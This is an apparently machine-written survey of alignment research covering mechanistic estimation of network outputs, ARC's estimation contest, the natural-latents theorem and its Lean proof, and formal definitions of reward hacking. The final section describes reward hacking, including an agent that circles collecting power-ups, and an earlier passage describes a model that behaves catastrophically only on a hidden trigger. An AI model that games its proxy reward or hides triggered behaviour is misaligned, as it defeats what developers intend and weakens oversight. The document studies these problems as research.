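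The example also shows how a mechanistic estimator can fail. If 60% of the values were +1, it would keep estimating "nearly zero" until it had checked a large share of the billion numbers. The Center claims that the imbalance would then have a reason, and that advice describing that reason would correct the estimate. Here the assumptions seem safe. Winer notes that mathematicians have proved that the two values are equally common in the long run, and that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis actually implies only one consequence of independence, that the sum of the first $N$ values grows hardly faster than $\sqrt N$, but this is all the estimator needs.

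### Random half-spaces

The Center's first toy instance starts with $k$ random directions in $n$-dimensional space. Each direction defines a half-space, the set of points on its side of the origin. The problem is to estimate what share of all points lies in every half-space. This share is also how often a one-layer network with random weights outputs all zeros, if each neuron replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function).

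The share for two directions is 1/4 if they are perpendicular and 1/3 if the angle between them is 60 degrees. An estimator that multiplied one half by itself $k$ times would ignore these angles, so it couldn't match sampling.

The Center's algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and processes one half-space at a time. At each step, it multiplies the current function by the half-space's indicator function, which equals 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside, and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most $d$. After the last step, it computes the exact average of the final polynomial. The degree $d$ is the largest for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$, so $d$ is 3 when the dimension $n$ is 100 and the sample budget $1/\varepsilon^2$ is a million.

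This instance drops "for all θ" because it has no learned parameters. The directions are the random context $c$, and there is nothing for π to explain. The remaining problem is to track many weak correlations at once, within the time sampling takes. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices, again without learned or worst-case parameters. The problem is open when a learning algorithm chooses the directions.

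Some of these estimators do strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these errors over all n is infinite. Hilton and colleagues found a mechanistic estimator for random formulas whose errors have a finite sum. They found another such estimator for a worst-case problem, the covariance of the output of a chain of linear maps. The counterexample of December 2026 shows that no such improvement is possible in general.

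### Random networks, layer by layer

The second instance is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function such as ReLU. The weights are independent random numbers, and each input follows a standard normal distribution. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over these inputs. Theorists more often average over all random networks, which is usually easier.

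Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, solve this by *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm picks a maximum order $K$ and works through the network:

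1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. All means are 0, all variances are 1, and everything else is 0.
2. When it reaches a set of weights, it computes the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error of its own.
3. When it reaches ReLU, it approximates the function by a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's values are likely to lie. From this and the old cumulants it calculates the new ones, leaving out terms that should be small.
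4. After the last layer, it returns the means.

A tiny network shows what the covariances contribute. Two neurons receive $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which both have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is 0.180. The next neuron takes the difference between these outputs, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 × 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If the difference followed a normal distribution, its average after another ReLU would be 0.227. Ignoring the covariance would give 0.329. The true average is 0.178. The estimate that includes the covariance is still off because the difference doesn't follow a normal distribution, and higher cumulants measure this departure from normality. In a wide network each neuron adds up many inputs, so the distributions are much closer to normal and the error is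 smaller.

The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the width $n$ grows, but the variance of a single neuron does not. Approximating the variances in the same way as the covariances therefore leaves an error that does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues had to correct for it. When they removed this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer improved the estimate.

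With both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error of about $1/n^K$ and takes about $n^{K+1}$ steps. If $n$ is 1,000, then ignoring constant factors, reaching a squared error of one in a million takes a billion steps with $K = 2$, while sampling takes a trillion. For a squared error just under one in a thousand, $K = 1$ isn't quite accurate enough, so the algorithm still needs a billion steps, the same as sampling. The basic algorithm is therefore guaranteed only to match sampling. Storing the cumulants more compactly makes it faster by a factor of $n$ for squared errors on the order of $1/n^2$ or smaller.

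The theorems cover fixed-depth networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLU, as the width goes to infinity, and the error is averaged over random weights. The tolerance can't shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. This instance again drops the general claim's learned parameters and advice, and it also restricts "for all ε". Even for random MLPs, it is open whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the tolerance goes to zero.

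Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 agree with the theory where the networks are shallow. Wu and colleagues compared each estimate with an average over 17 billion samples. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the compact algorithm's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. (These figures count operations. In clock time, minor steps that the team had not optimised took up most of the running time.)

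Rare events gave the most encouraging results. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 only when its input is above 3, then gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would almost always miss an event with a probability of about one in 570,000, but the algorithm estimated the probability of such events with a relative error under 30%.

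### A trained second layer

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their high-order cumulants are small. Someone who can choose the weights can make the low-order cumulants cancel and leave the high-order ones large. The Center's third instance allows this in a limited way. Its network has one very wide hidden layer, with random weights in the first layer and arbitrary or trained weights in the second.

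This restores "for all θ", with the second layer as θ, and π now serves a purpose. The Center approximates the network's output before the final activation by a polynomial in the inputs, and puts the polynomial's coefficients in π. With 100 inputs and 10 million hidden neurons, an explanation may contain about 10 million numbers, which is enough for the roughly one million third-order coefficients but not for the 100 million fourth-order ones. The Center believes an explaining algorithm could learn the coefficients in π while the network trains.

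The estimator then has to turn the coefficients into an average output by adding up an infinite series. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. For layers that are large but not enormous, the Center reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

### Random recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, feeding its output back in as input. Dropping learned parameters makes other toy instances much easier, but it may not help much here. An ordinary random network has fresh weights in every layer, so an accidental pattern in one layer is unlikely to fit with the next, whereas in a recurrent network any pattern acts at every step. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, so a random one could contain a working program by chance.

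The same difficulty is easier to see with random programs, each stopped after a million steps. Each program has a fixed probability of being drawn, so once the allowed average error is small enough, a persistent error on even one program violates the bound. An estimator that gets ever more accurate on average must therefore eventually be right about every program, including highly structured ones, and it has to find their structure without advice.

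The Center thinks that solving random recurrent networks could be a major step towards the whole principle. The plan would be to find an estimator that works without advice on any program that has no much shorter equivalent running about as fast. For a structured program, the advice π would be the short equivalent, and the estimator would work on that instead. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one if structured programs can always be compressed this way, which nobody has proved.

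| Toy instance | Dropped from the general claim | Difficulty kept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | Learned parameters, advice, more than one layer | Many weak correlations | Solved |
| Random MLPs | Learned parameters, advice, growing depth, very small tolerances | Errors that build up through nonlinear layers | Solved for large width and fixed depth |
| Two layers, the second trained | A trained first layer, narrow hidden layers | Worst-case parameters, and explanations that training must find | Partly solved |
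| Random recurrent networks | Learned parameters, advice | Structure that arises by chance | Open |

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened the random-MLP instance to outsiders through a contest on AIcrowd, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron. They may use any method, including sampling, but the Center strongly expects the best algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd multiplies the mean squared error in the last layer by the share of the computing budget used, counting any share below one half as one half.

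The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. The first prize round, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, used 32 layers of the same width. Sampling did better than the Center had expected. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

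*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, relies on the public leaderboard rather than the final scoring with new networks. Plain sampling reached a squared error of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$. Many of the strongest published entries ran the network on a fixed set of about 66,000 input directions, spread out as evenly as possible, and reached about $2\times10^{-7}$. One team submitted both a method of this kind and a purely analytic one, which scored 18 times worse.

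But the analytic method used only about half a billion operations per network, enough for about 120 runs. By the contestants' own figures for sampling, 120 runs would give a squared error about a hundred times larger than the method's. So even at 32 layers, analysing the weights was far better than sampling with the same small amount of compute. However, contestants couldn't use the rest of the compute they were allowed, enough for about 65,000 runs, to improve accuracy, because tracking higher-order cumulants takes too much compute and helps too little at that depth. The method also relied on constants fitted to 160 other networks, so it is doubtful whether its estimates are fully mechanistic.

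In a separate test, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling, using equal compute, at several widths and depths. With 12 layers, the analytic method was more accurate at every width. Sampling became more accurate at some depth below 24 layers for width 64, but not before about 48 layers for width 1,024. The two were about equally accurate at width 256 and 32 layers, the size used in the first prize round.

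These results count against the Center's prediction about which methods would win. They don't refute the theorem of Wu and colleagues, which concerns fixed depth and growing width, or the MSP, which is only the claim that a good estimator exists. The redesigned networks are closer to the case the theorem covers. Their depth-to-width ratio is 1 to 64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had already beaten sampling. A win for mechanistic methods on the redesigned networks would therefore be weaker evidence that they can handle depth.

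The score also measures only part of what the Center wants from the contest. It set aside a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* express less interest in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. The Center did encourage contestants to use language models, partly to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear measure of success. Its experience with the conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in December suggests also considering whether AI systems are likely to solve a toy instance soon. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a strategic mistake to spend so long on a formal problem when AI systems predictably had a good chance of solving it soon.

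### Do random networks leave out the hard part?

People worry about trained networks because of what they learn in training, which a random network lacks. The Center's progress on random networks might therefore have little bearing on the trained networks that people worry about.

The Center replies with an analogy to proof by induction. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes networks before training as part of the "base case". The inductive step would be to update the estimator each time training changes the weights, treating the weights as a mixture of structure selected by training and a random remainder. Hilton expects this to be much harder. A method for random networks would still be useful in that step, since it gives the average output to expect if the weights have no special structure. If a trained network's average output is far from that estimate,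 the network must have structure that still needs explaining.

One experiment gives a hint of how much harder the next step is. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, without running either on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the imitator stops being random as soon as training starts.

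In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) directs readers to David Matolcsi's criticisms of the agenda, which deal with finding explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection and estimating low probabilities. The criticisms came out before most of the work on the MSP, but the solved instances answer them only in part, because those instances don't test whether anyone can find explanations. In the train-and-explain version, the "training" algorithm for a random network just returns random weights, so the explaining algorithm has nothing to observe and π might as well be empty. The network with a trained second layer is the first instance to test whether explanations can be found, and work on it is unfinished.

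Another gap is that the random-network instances use inputs with a known mathematical distribution, whereas the association in Matolcsi's example of "Obama" after "Barack" comes from data about the world. Winer accepts that nobody can work out mechanistically how often people ask for homework help. He thinks it is safe to learn such facts from samples, because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, while the model may have been. He also says the Center has spent very little time on this problem.

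The solved instances are more useful for low probabilities, since cumulant propagation estimated rare events well in random networks. But the inputs to those networks were easy to generate. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Developers would want to remove that behaviour even though they couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

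## Error measures and constants: approximate natural latents

In the matching sampling principle, "accurate" means the squared error stays below a stated bound. People often use "approximately" without defining it, and whether their claim is true can depend on what they mean by it.

If $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$, but when the equalities are only approximate, the errors can add up. If each of 1,000 planks matches the next to within a millimetre, the first and last may differ by almost a metre. Lengths obey the *triangle inequality*, so the error after two steps is at most the sum of the two errors. Some common ways of comparing probability distributions don't obey it, and then two tiny errors can combine into a huge one. This is one reason an exact claim can have a proof of a few lines while its approximate version takes more than a year to prove.

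Making an approximate claim precise requires choosing an error measure, a way to combine several errors, and a bound on how much the error may grow.

### Do different minds share concepts?

The intuition is that different minds in the same environment settle on much the same concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find recognisably human concepts inside neural networks. But shared concepts aren't obviously guaranteed, because two models of the world can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables.

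Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that would guarantee it. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, $X$ and $Y$. Each agent explains the connection between $X$ and $Y$ with a *latent*, a variable in the agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. The latent *mediates* if $X$ and $Y$ are independent given its value. For example, temperature mediates between two separate portions of gas in a container at equilibrium, because once you know the temperature, learning the detailed state of one portion gives you almost no further information about the other.

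Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob could use $X$ or $Y$ itself, since both trivially mediate. So Alice's latent must be a function of $X$ alone and of $Y$ alone, a property that Wentworth and Lorell call *redundancy*. Temperature has this property, because a thermometer in either portion gives the same reading. Redundancy is also sufficient, because $X$ and $Y$ share information only through Bob's latent, so anything that each of them determines on its own must be in Bob's latent too.

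A *natural latent* is one that both mediates and is redundant. Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

### Two definitions of redundancy

The *entropy* $H(X)$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the number it takes for someone who already knows $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$ is the number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $X$, and $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$ is the same quantity for someone who already knows $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions of a natural latent $\Lambda$, each with three errors that should be zero or small:

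| Condition | Error of a stochastic natural latent | Error of a deterministic natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$ | $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$ |
| Redundancy in $X$ | $I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)$ | $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ |
| Redundancy in $Y$ | $I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)$ | $H(\Lambda\mid Y)$ |

The stochastic definition requires each part of the world to contain all the information about $\Lambda$ that the other part does, while the deterministic one requires each part to determine $\Lambda$ completely.

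A coin of unknown bias shows the difference. Suppose the chance of heads, $\Lambda$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 2,000 times, and $X$ and $Y$ are the first and second batches of 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias has no mediation error. Once Carol has seen one batch, the other narrows her estimate of the bias by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, so each stochastic redundancy error is about $\log_2\sqrt2 = 0.5$ bits. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information. But $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is infinite, because no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly.

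A deterministic latent has to be coarser. Carol could record only whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch determines this to within 0.058 bits. But this leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained, and the mediation error is about 2.9 bits. If Carol instead records which of eight equal intervals contains the share of heads, the mediation error falls to about 1.2 bits and the redundancy error rises to about 0.35 bits.

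Alice's guarantee requires the deterministic definition. She could add private coin flips to a stochastic natural latent and it would still meet all three conditions, but Bob could not reproduce the flips. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, though, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

### The exact case

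When all the errors are zero, the answer is yes. The proof uses a table of the probabilities of each pair of values, such as this one:

| | $Y=1$ | $Y=2$ | $Y=3$ | $Y=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=2$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| $X=4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Let $\Lambda$ be an exact stochastic natural latent. If a row and a column meet in a nonzero cell, they give the same probabilities for $\Lambda$, because once we know one, learning the other doesn't change those probabilities. If we link every such row and column, those connected by a chain of links form a *block*, and all rows and columns in a block give the same probabilities for $\Lambda$. The table above has two blocks.

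No value of $\Lambda$ can occur in both blocks. If one did, $X$ and $Y$ would be independent given that value, so $X$ could sometimes come from the first block while $Y$ came from the second, but those cells have probability zero.

Within a block, learning the value of $\Lambda$ doesn't change the probabilities of the cells, because that value has the same probability given any cell in the block. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given the value, so they are also independent given just the block, which means the block's label mediates between them. Each row and each column belongs to a single block, so either $X$ or $Y$ alone determines the label. The label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent.

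If a total probability of one in a million is spread over the empty cells, all the rows and columns join into a single block. The label then has only one value, so it carries no information, and its mediation error is 0.97 bits. The old label still has errors of only around 0.00002 bits, but the proof's construction no longer produces it. Carol's coin is even further from the exact case. The two batches tend to have similar shares of heads, so the large probabilities form a band along the diagonal of the table, with no obvious place to cut it into blocks.

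### What "roughly" has to exclude

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate version. They conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists with each error at most ε, then a deterministic one exists with errors of "roughly" ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, and anything much larger would be a judgement call.

Without such a limit the claim is trivial, because two kinds of deterministic latent always exist. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is a mediation error of $I(X;Y)$. A copy of $X$ mediates perfectly, and its only error is a redundancy error of $H(X\mid Y)$. For Carol's two batches, the constant has an error of 3.9 bits, so it already satisfies any error bound at least that large.

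### The proof of August 2025

Four months later they announced a proof with a bound of 9ε, in Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The first step was *resampling*. It replaces $\Lambda$ with a new variable $\Lambda'$, drawn at random according to what $Y$ alone reveals about $\Lambda$:

$$P[x, y, \lambda'] = P[x,y]\;P[\Lambda=\lambda'\mid y].$$

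One redundancy condition now holds exactly, since $X$ provides no information about $\Lambda'$ beyond what $Y$ provides. Wentworth and Lorell's separate post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* contained a proof that the other redundancy error grows by at most a factor of nine.

They measured errors with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

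which is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode draws from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. The mutual informations in the stochastic definition are KL divergences too. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. But when $P$ and $Q$ are nearly the same, it is close to a multiple of an ordinary squared distance, and distances do obey it. So Wentworth and Lorell first shrank all the errors in proportion, by setting the latent to a dummy value almost all of the time, and then used this approximation.

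In October 2025, after about 20 hours working through the proof, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this step was invalid. The approximation requires the *ratio* of $P$ to $Q$ to be close to 1 for each outcome, but shrinking the errors only makes the differences between $P$ and $Q$ small and leaves the ratios unchanged. If an outcome has probability $100z$ under $P$ and $z$ under $Q$, the KL divergence is about $361z$ with natural logarithms, but the approximation gives $162z$. The approximation is off by the same factor however small $z$ is.

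The lemma was also false. In Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample, the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found others in which it grows by an arbitrarily large factor. Some of these involve probabilities around $10^{-90}$, so they are easy to dismiss as rounding errors, as Wentworth and Lorell had done with similar cases in their own numerical tests. One of the two people who found the flaw made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for the bug.

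### A different error measure

KL divergence can weight a rare event very differently depending on its direction. Suppose $P$ gives some event a probability of 1% and $Q$ gives it $10^{-30}$. Then $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.92 bits, because a code designed for $Q$ uses far more bits than necessary when the event happens. In the other direction, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is only 0.014 bits.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their average $M$:

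$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M).$$

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds one bit. In the example it is about 0.005 bits. Most importantly for the proof, its square root obeys the triangle inequality.

At the end of October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used this to repair the failed step. Let $a$ be the original error on the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, and $b$ the error on either of the other two conditions. After resampling, $b$ becomes at most

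$$(2\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2.$$

If both are 0.01, the new error is at most 0.09. So the lemma holds with a small constant under one error measure but fails for every constant under another.

A commenter on Lorell's repair suggested why. A KL divergence is an average under its first distribution. The lemma assumed that errors were small on average under the original distribution, but its conclusion concerned an average under the resampled one, where outcomes that had negligible probability can become much more likely. A result that Wentworth and Lorell had proved earlier that month supports this explanation. If all the averages are under the original distribution, the two redundancy errors add up, even with KL divergence.

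The repair wasn't enough to prove the whole theorem, because the later steps of the August proof were calculations with KL errors. It is also unclear whether Jensen-Shannon divergence is the right measure. KL divergence has an obvious meaning for an agent that makes predictions, namely how much worse its predictions are when it uses the wrong model. Lorell called Jensen-Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc and wanted a better reason for choosing it than that it makes the proof work.

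### From 1771 to 7

The conjecture might still have been true under the original measure. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched for counterexamples by computer. They compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the same sum for the best stochastic latent, and the largest ratio they found was about 1.82. They also came close to a proof for two variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

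They hoped to prove the general case using only constants and copies. It would have been enough to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of $I(X;Y)$, $H(X\mid Y)$ and $H(Y\mid X)$. A reply to their post ruled this out with a counterexample. Let $X$ and $Y$ be random strings of $2k$ bits that agree on the first $k$ bits and are otherwise independent. The first $k$ bits are a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities equal $k$ bits.

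In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a proof in Lean. It establishes that there is a constant $C$ such that for all $X$ and $Y$ with finitely many values, and for every latent $\Lambda$, some function $\Gamma$ of $X$ and $Y$ satisfies

$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)+I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)\,\big].$$

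Lorell's proof gave $C = 1771$. Lean checked the proof, and people checked that the statement was the one they had intended. Others, also working with language models, soon lowered the constant to 698, 517 and 96. Another Lean proof, combining several contributors' work, brought it below 7.

The constant can't go much lower. Lorell had expected a true value of around 1.84, close to Gillen and Harwood's figure. Contributors then found distributions that require a constant of at least 1.95, then 1.96, and finally more than 2. The last result is a computer calculation with exact arithmetic, not a Lean proof. A constant of 2 is enough in a binary special case, so the searches over small examples had missed the worst cases.

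Carol's coin shows how much the constant $C$ matters. The bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so $C = 7$ guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 7 bits. But at 1,000 flips per batch, a latent that is constant has an error of only 3.9 bits. The batches share half a bit more information each time their length doubles, so the theorem guarantees something better than a constant latent only from about 75,000 flips per batch. With $C = 1771$, each batch would need about $10^{1067}$ flips. Yet the eight intervals already give a deterministic latent with a total error of about 1.6 bits at 1,000 flips.

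### Adding the errors or capping one of them

The original bounty asked for a limit on each error separately, while the Lean theorem limits their sum. This makes only a modest difference, because the sum of three errors is at most three times the largest. If each stochastic error is at most ε, a constant of 7 for the sum keeps every deterministic error below 21ε, which is still well above the 2ε or 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell had in mind. The choice also changes how bad a counterexample looks. One of Gillen and Harwood's examples against the resampling lemma gave a ratio of 9.77 when they divided by the largest original error and 3.39 when they used the sum.

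The claim is false if the errors are combined in another way. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. A reader then posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model.

Let $X$ be a fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be a copy of $X$ that is wrong with probability $q = 0.1$. An event with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so $H(X\mid Y) = 0.469$ and $I(X;Y) = 0.531$. Independently of $X$ and $Y$, the stochastic latent $V$ reveals $X$ with probability $\lambda = 0.1$ and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 90% of 0.531, because a blank leaves the dependence between $X$ and $Y$ unchanged. Its redundancy error is 10% of 0.469, because $V$ adds information about $X$ beyond what $Y$ provides only when it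 reveals $X$.

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of $X$ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The constant function's mediation error is slightly above the cap of 0.478. Every other function of $X$ and $Y$ has redundancy errors totalling at least 0.469. This follows from placing the four possible pairs in a two-by-two table. Each row or column in which the function takes two different values adds half of 0.469 to the total. The four cells form a ring in which each cell shares a row with one neighbour and a column with the other, and a function that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the ring.

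So the redundancy error has to rise from 0.047 to 0.469, a factor of 10. In general the factor is $1/\lambda$, which is 1,000 when $\lambda = 0.001$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, so no single constant works for every $\lambda$. But the example doesn't rule out a constant if the errors are added together, because a copy of $X$ then has a smaller total error than $V$.

The capped version fails because a stochastic latent can switch randomly between a constant and a copy, and so achieve any compromise between their errors, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. The failure is narrow, because if the cap is 0.01 bits higher than the mediation error of $V$, the constant is allowed again once λ is below about 0.019. The same family of examples also doesn't refute a version that lets the mediation error double.

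Claude Opus 5 suggested another strengthening, in which the mediation error counts $w$ times as much as the redundancy errors. For any fixed $w$, this follows from the Lean theorem with a constant of at most $C\max(w, 1/w)$. It is harder to determine whether one constant works for every $w$.

| Version of the claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An exact stochastic natural latent implies an exact deterministic one. | True, by the block argument. |
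| Errors of ε imply errors of "roughly" ε. | Not well-posed until someone fixes the bound. |
| Resampling multiplies the redundancy error by at most a constant. | False with KL divergence. With Jensen-Shannon divergence, the new error is at most five times the sum of the original errors. |
| The sum of the errors grows by at most a factor $C$. | Proved for $C = 7$, false for $C = 2$. |
| The mediation error doesn't grow, and the redundancy errors grow by at most a constant factor. | False for every constant. |
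| One constant works for every weighting of the errors. | Not settled by the Lean theorem. |

### From the theorem back to shared concepts

The new theorem can be combined with the guarantee for Alice and Bob. In its approximate form, the guarantee is that Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ determines a redundant variable $\Gamma$ up to an error of

$$H(\Gamma\mid\Lambda_B)\;\le\; I(X;Y\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y).$$

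Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent with three errors of 0.01 bits each. With $C = 7$, some $\Gamma$ has a total deterministic error of at most 0.21 bits. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of 0.01 bits, it determines $\Gamma$ to within 0.22 bits, and so does Alice's by the same reasoning. By a standard inequality, Bob's best guess at $\Gamma$ is then wrong at most 11% of the time. With $C = 1771$, the bound on $\Gamma$'s total error would have been 53 bits, which is too large to be useful for most purposes.

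*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "determines" as low conditional entropy, and a footnote leaves open whether this implies other senses of the word. Low conditional entropy does imply that Bob can usually guess $\Gamma$ correctly, but the converse is false. If $\Gamma$ is predictable 99.9% of the time and otherwise a random string of 10,000 bits, Bob will almost always guess it correctly, although its conditional entropy is 10 bits.

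Alice and Bob share $\Gamma$ in this way, which may be much coarser than Alice's original concept and is sometimes just a constant. The theorem also guarantees only that $\Gamma$ exists, and Lorell would like a constructive proof that shows how to find it.

The guarantee assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about $X$ and $Y$, agree on where to divide the world into $X$ and $Y$, and each have a latent that explains the whole connection between $X$ and $Y$. These are strong assumptions, and even when they hold, there may be no natural latent to share. For the noisy copy above, no deterministic latent has a total error below 0.469 bits, which is most of the 0.531 bits that $X$ and $Y$ have in common.

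Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real minds would use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between $X$ and $Y$, so a system that must predict one from the other with limited capacity has a reason to store it. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it for trained networks. There is evidence that networks converge on similar representations, but it doesn't show that those representations are natural latents.

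In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected the approximate theorem to underlie almost all of their later work on natural latents. But one of the people who improved the constant a year later didn't think the theorem was especially important to the wider research on shared abstractions, and had worked on it partly because it was a good challenge. Even when both agents have a natural latent, they still have to work out which of their words refers to it.

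## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Lean could check Lorell's proof about natural latents, but it couldn't check whether the theorem was the intended one, because nobody has written the intention in a formal language. A proof can therefore be correct even if its theorem doesn't say what was meant.

### Carnap and Lakatos

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one *explication*. He gave four criteria for a good replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the same cases, and it should have exact rules of use. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it appears in many general laws, and as simple as the other criteria allow. One of his examples was "fish", which in everyday speech once included whales. Biologists adopted a narrower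 concept because far more is true of all the animals it covers. Carnap added that nobody can decide exactly whether an explication is right, because the old concept isn't exact.

Imre Lakatos described how definitions change once people start proving things about them. His main example, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), was Euler's formula, the claim that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always make 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which makes 4. A mathematician could refuse to call the hollow cube a polyhedron, or restrict the formula to convex solids. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and look for the step that fails. Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible here because the surface is in two separate pieces. The improved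 theorem covers the solids for which that step works, so its definition comes from the proof.

### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers have defined reward hacking several times since 2022, with different results. Developers train a system on a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, which measures what they want. The intuition is that a good enough proxy is safe to optimise. In one boat-racing game, the proxy counted points, and the trained agent went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

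Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total true reward of a policy π, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, they are *unhackable*. This happens trivially if one of them gives every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically.

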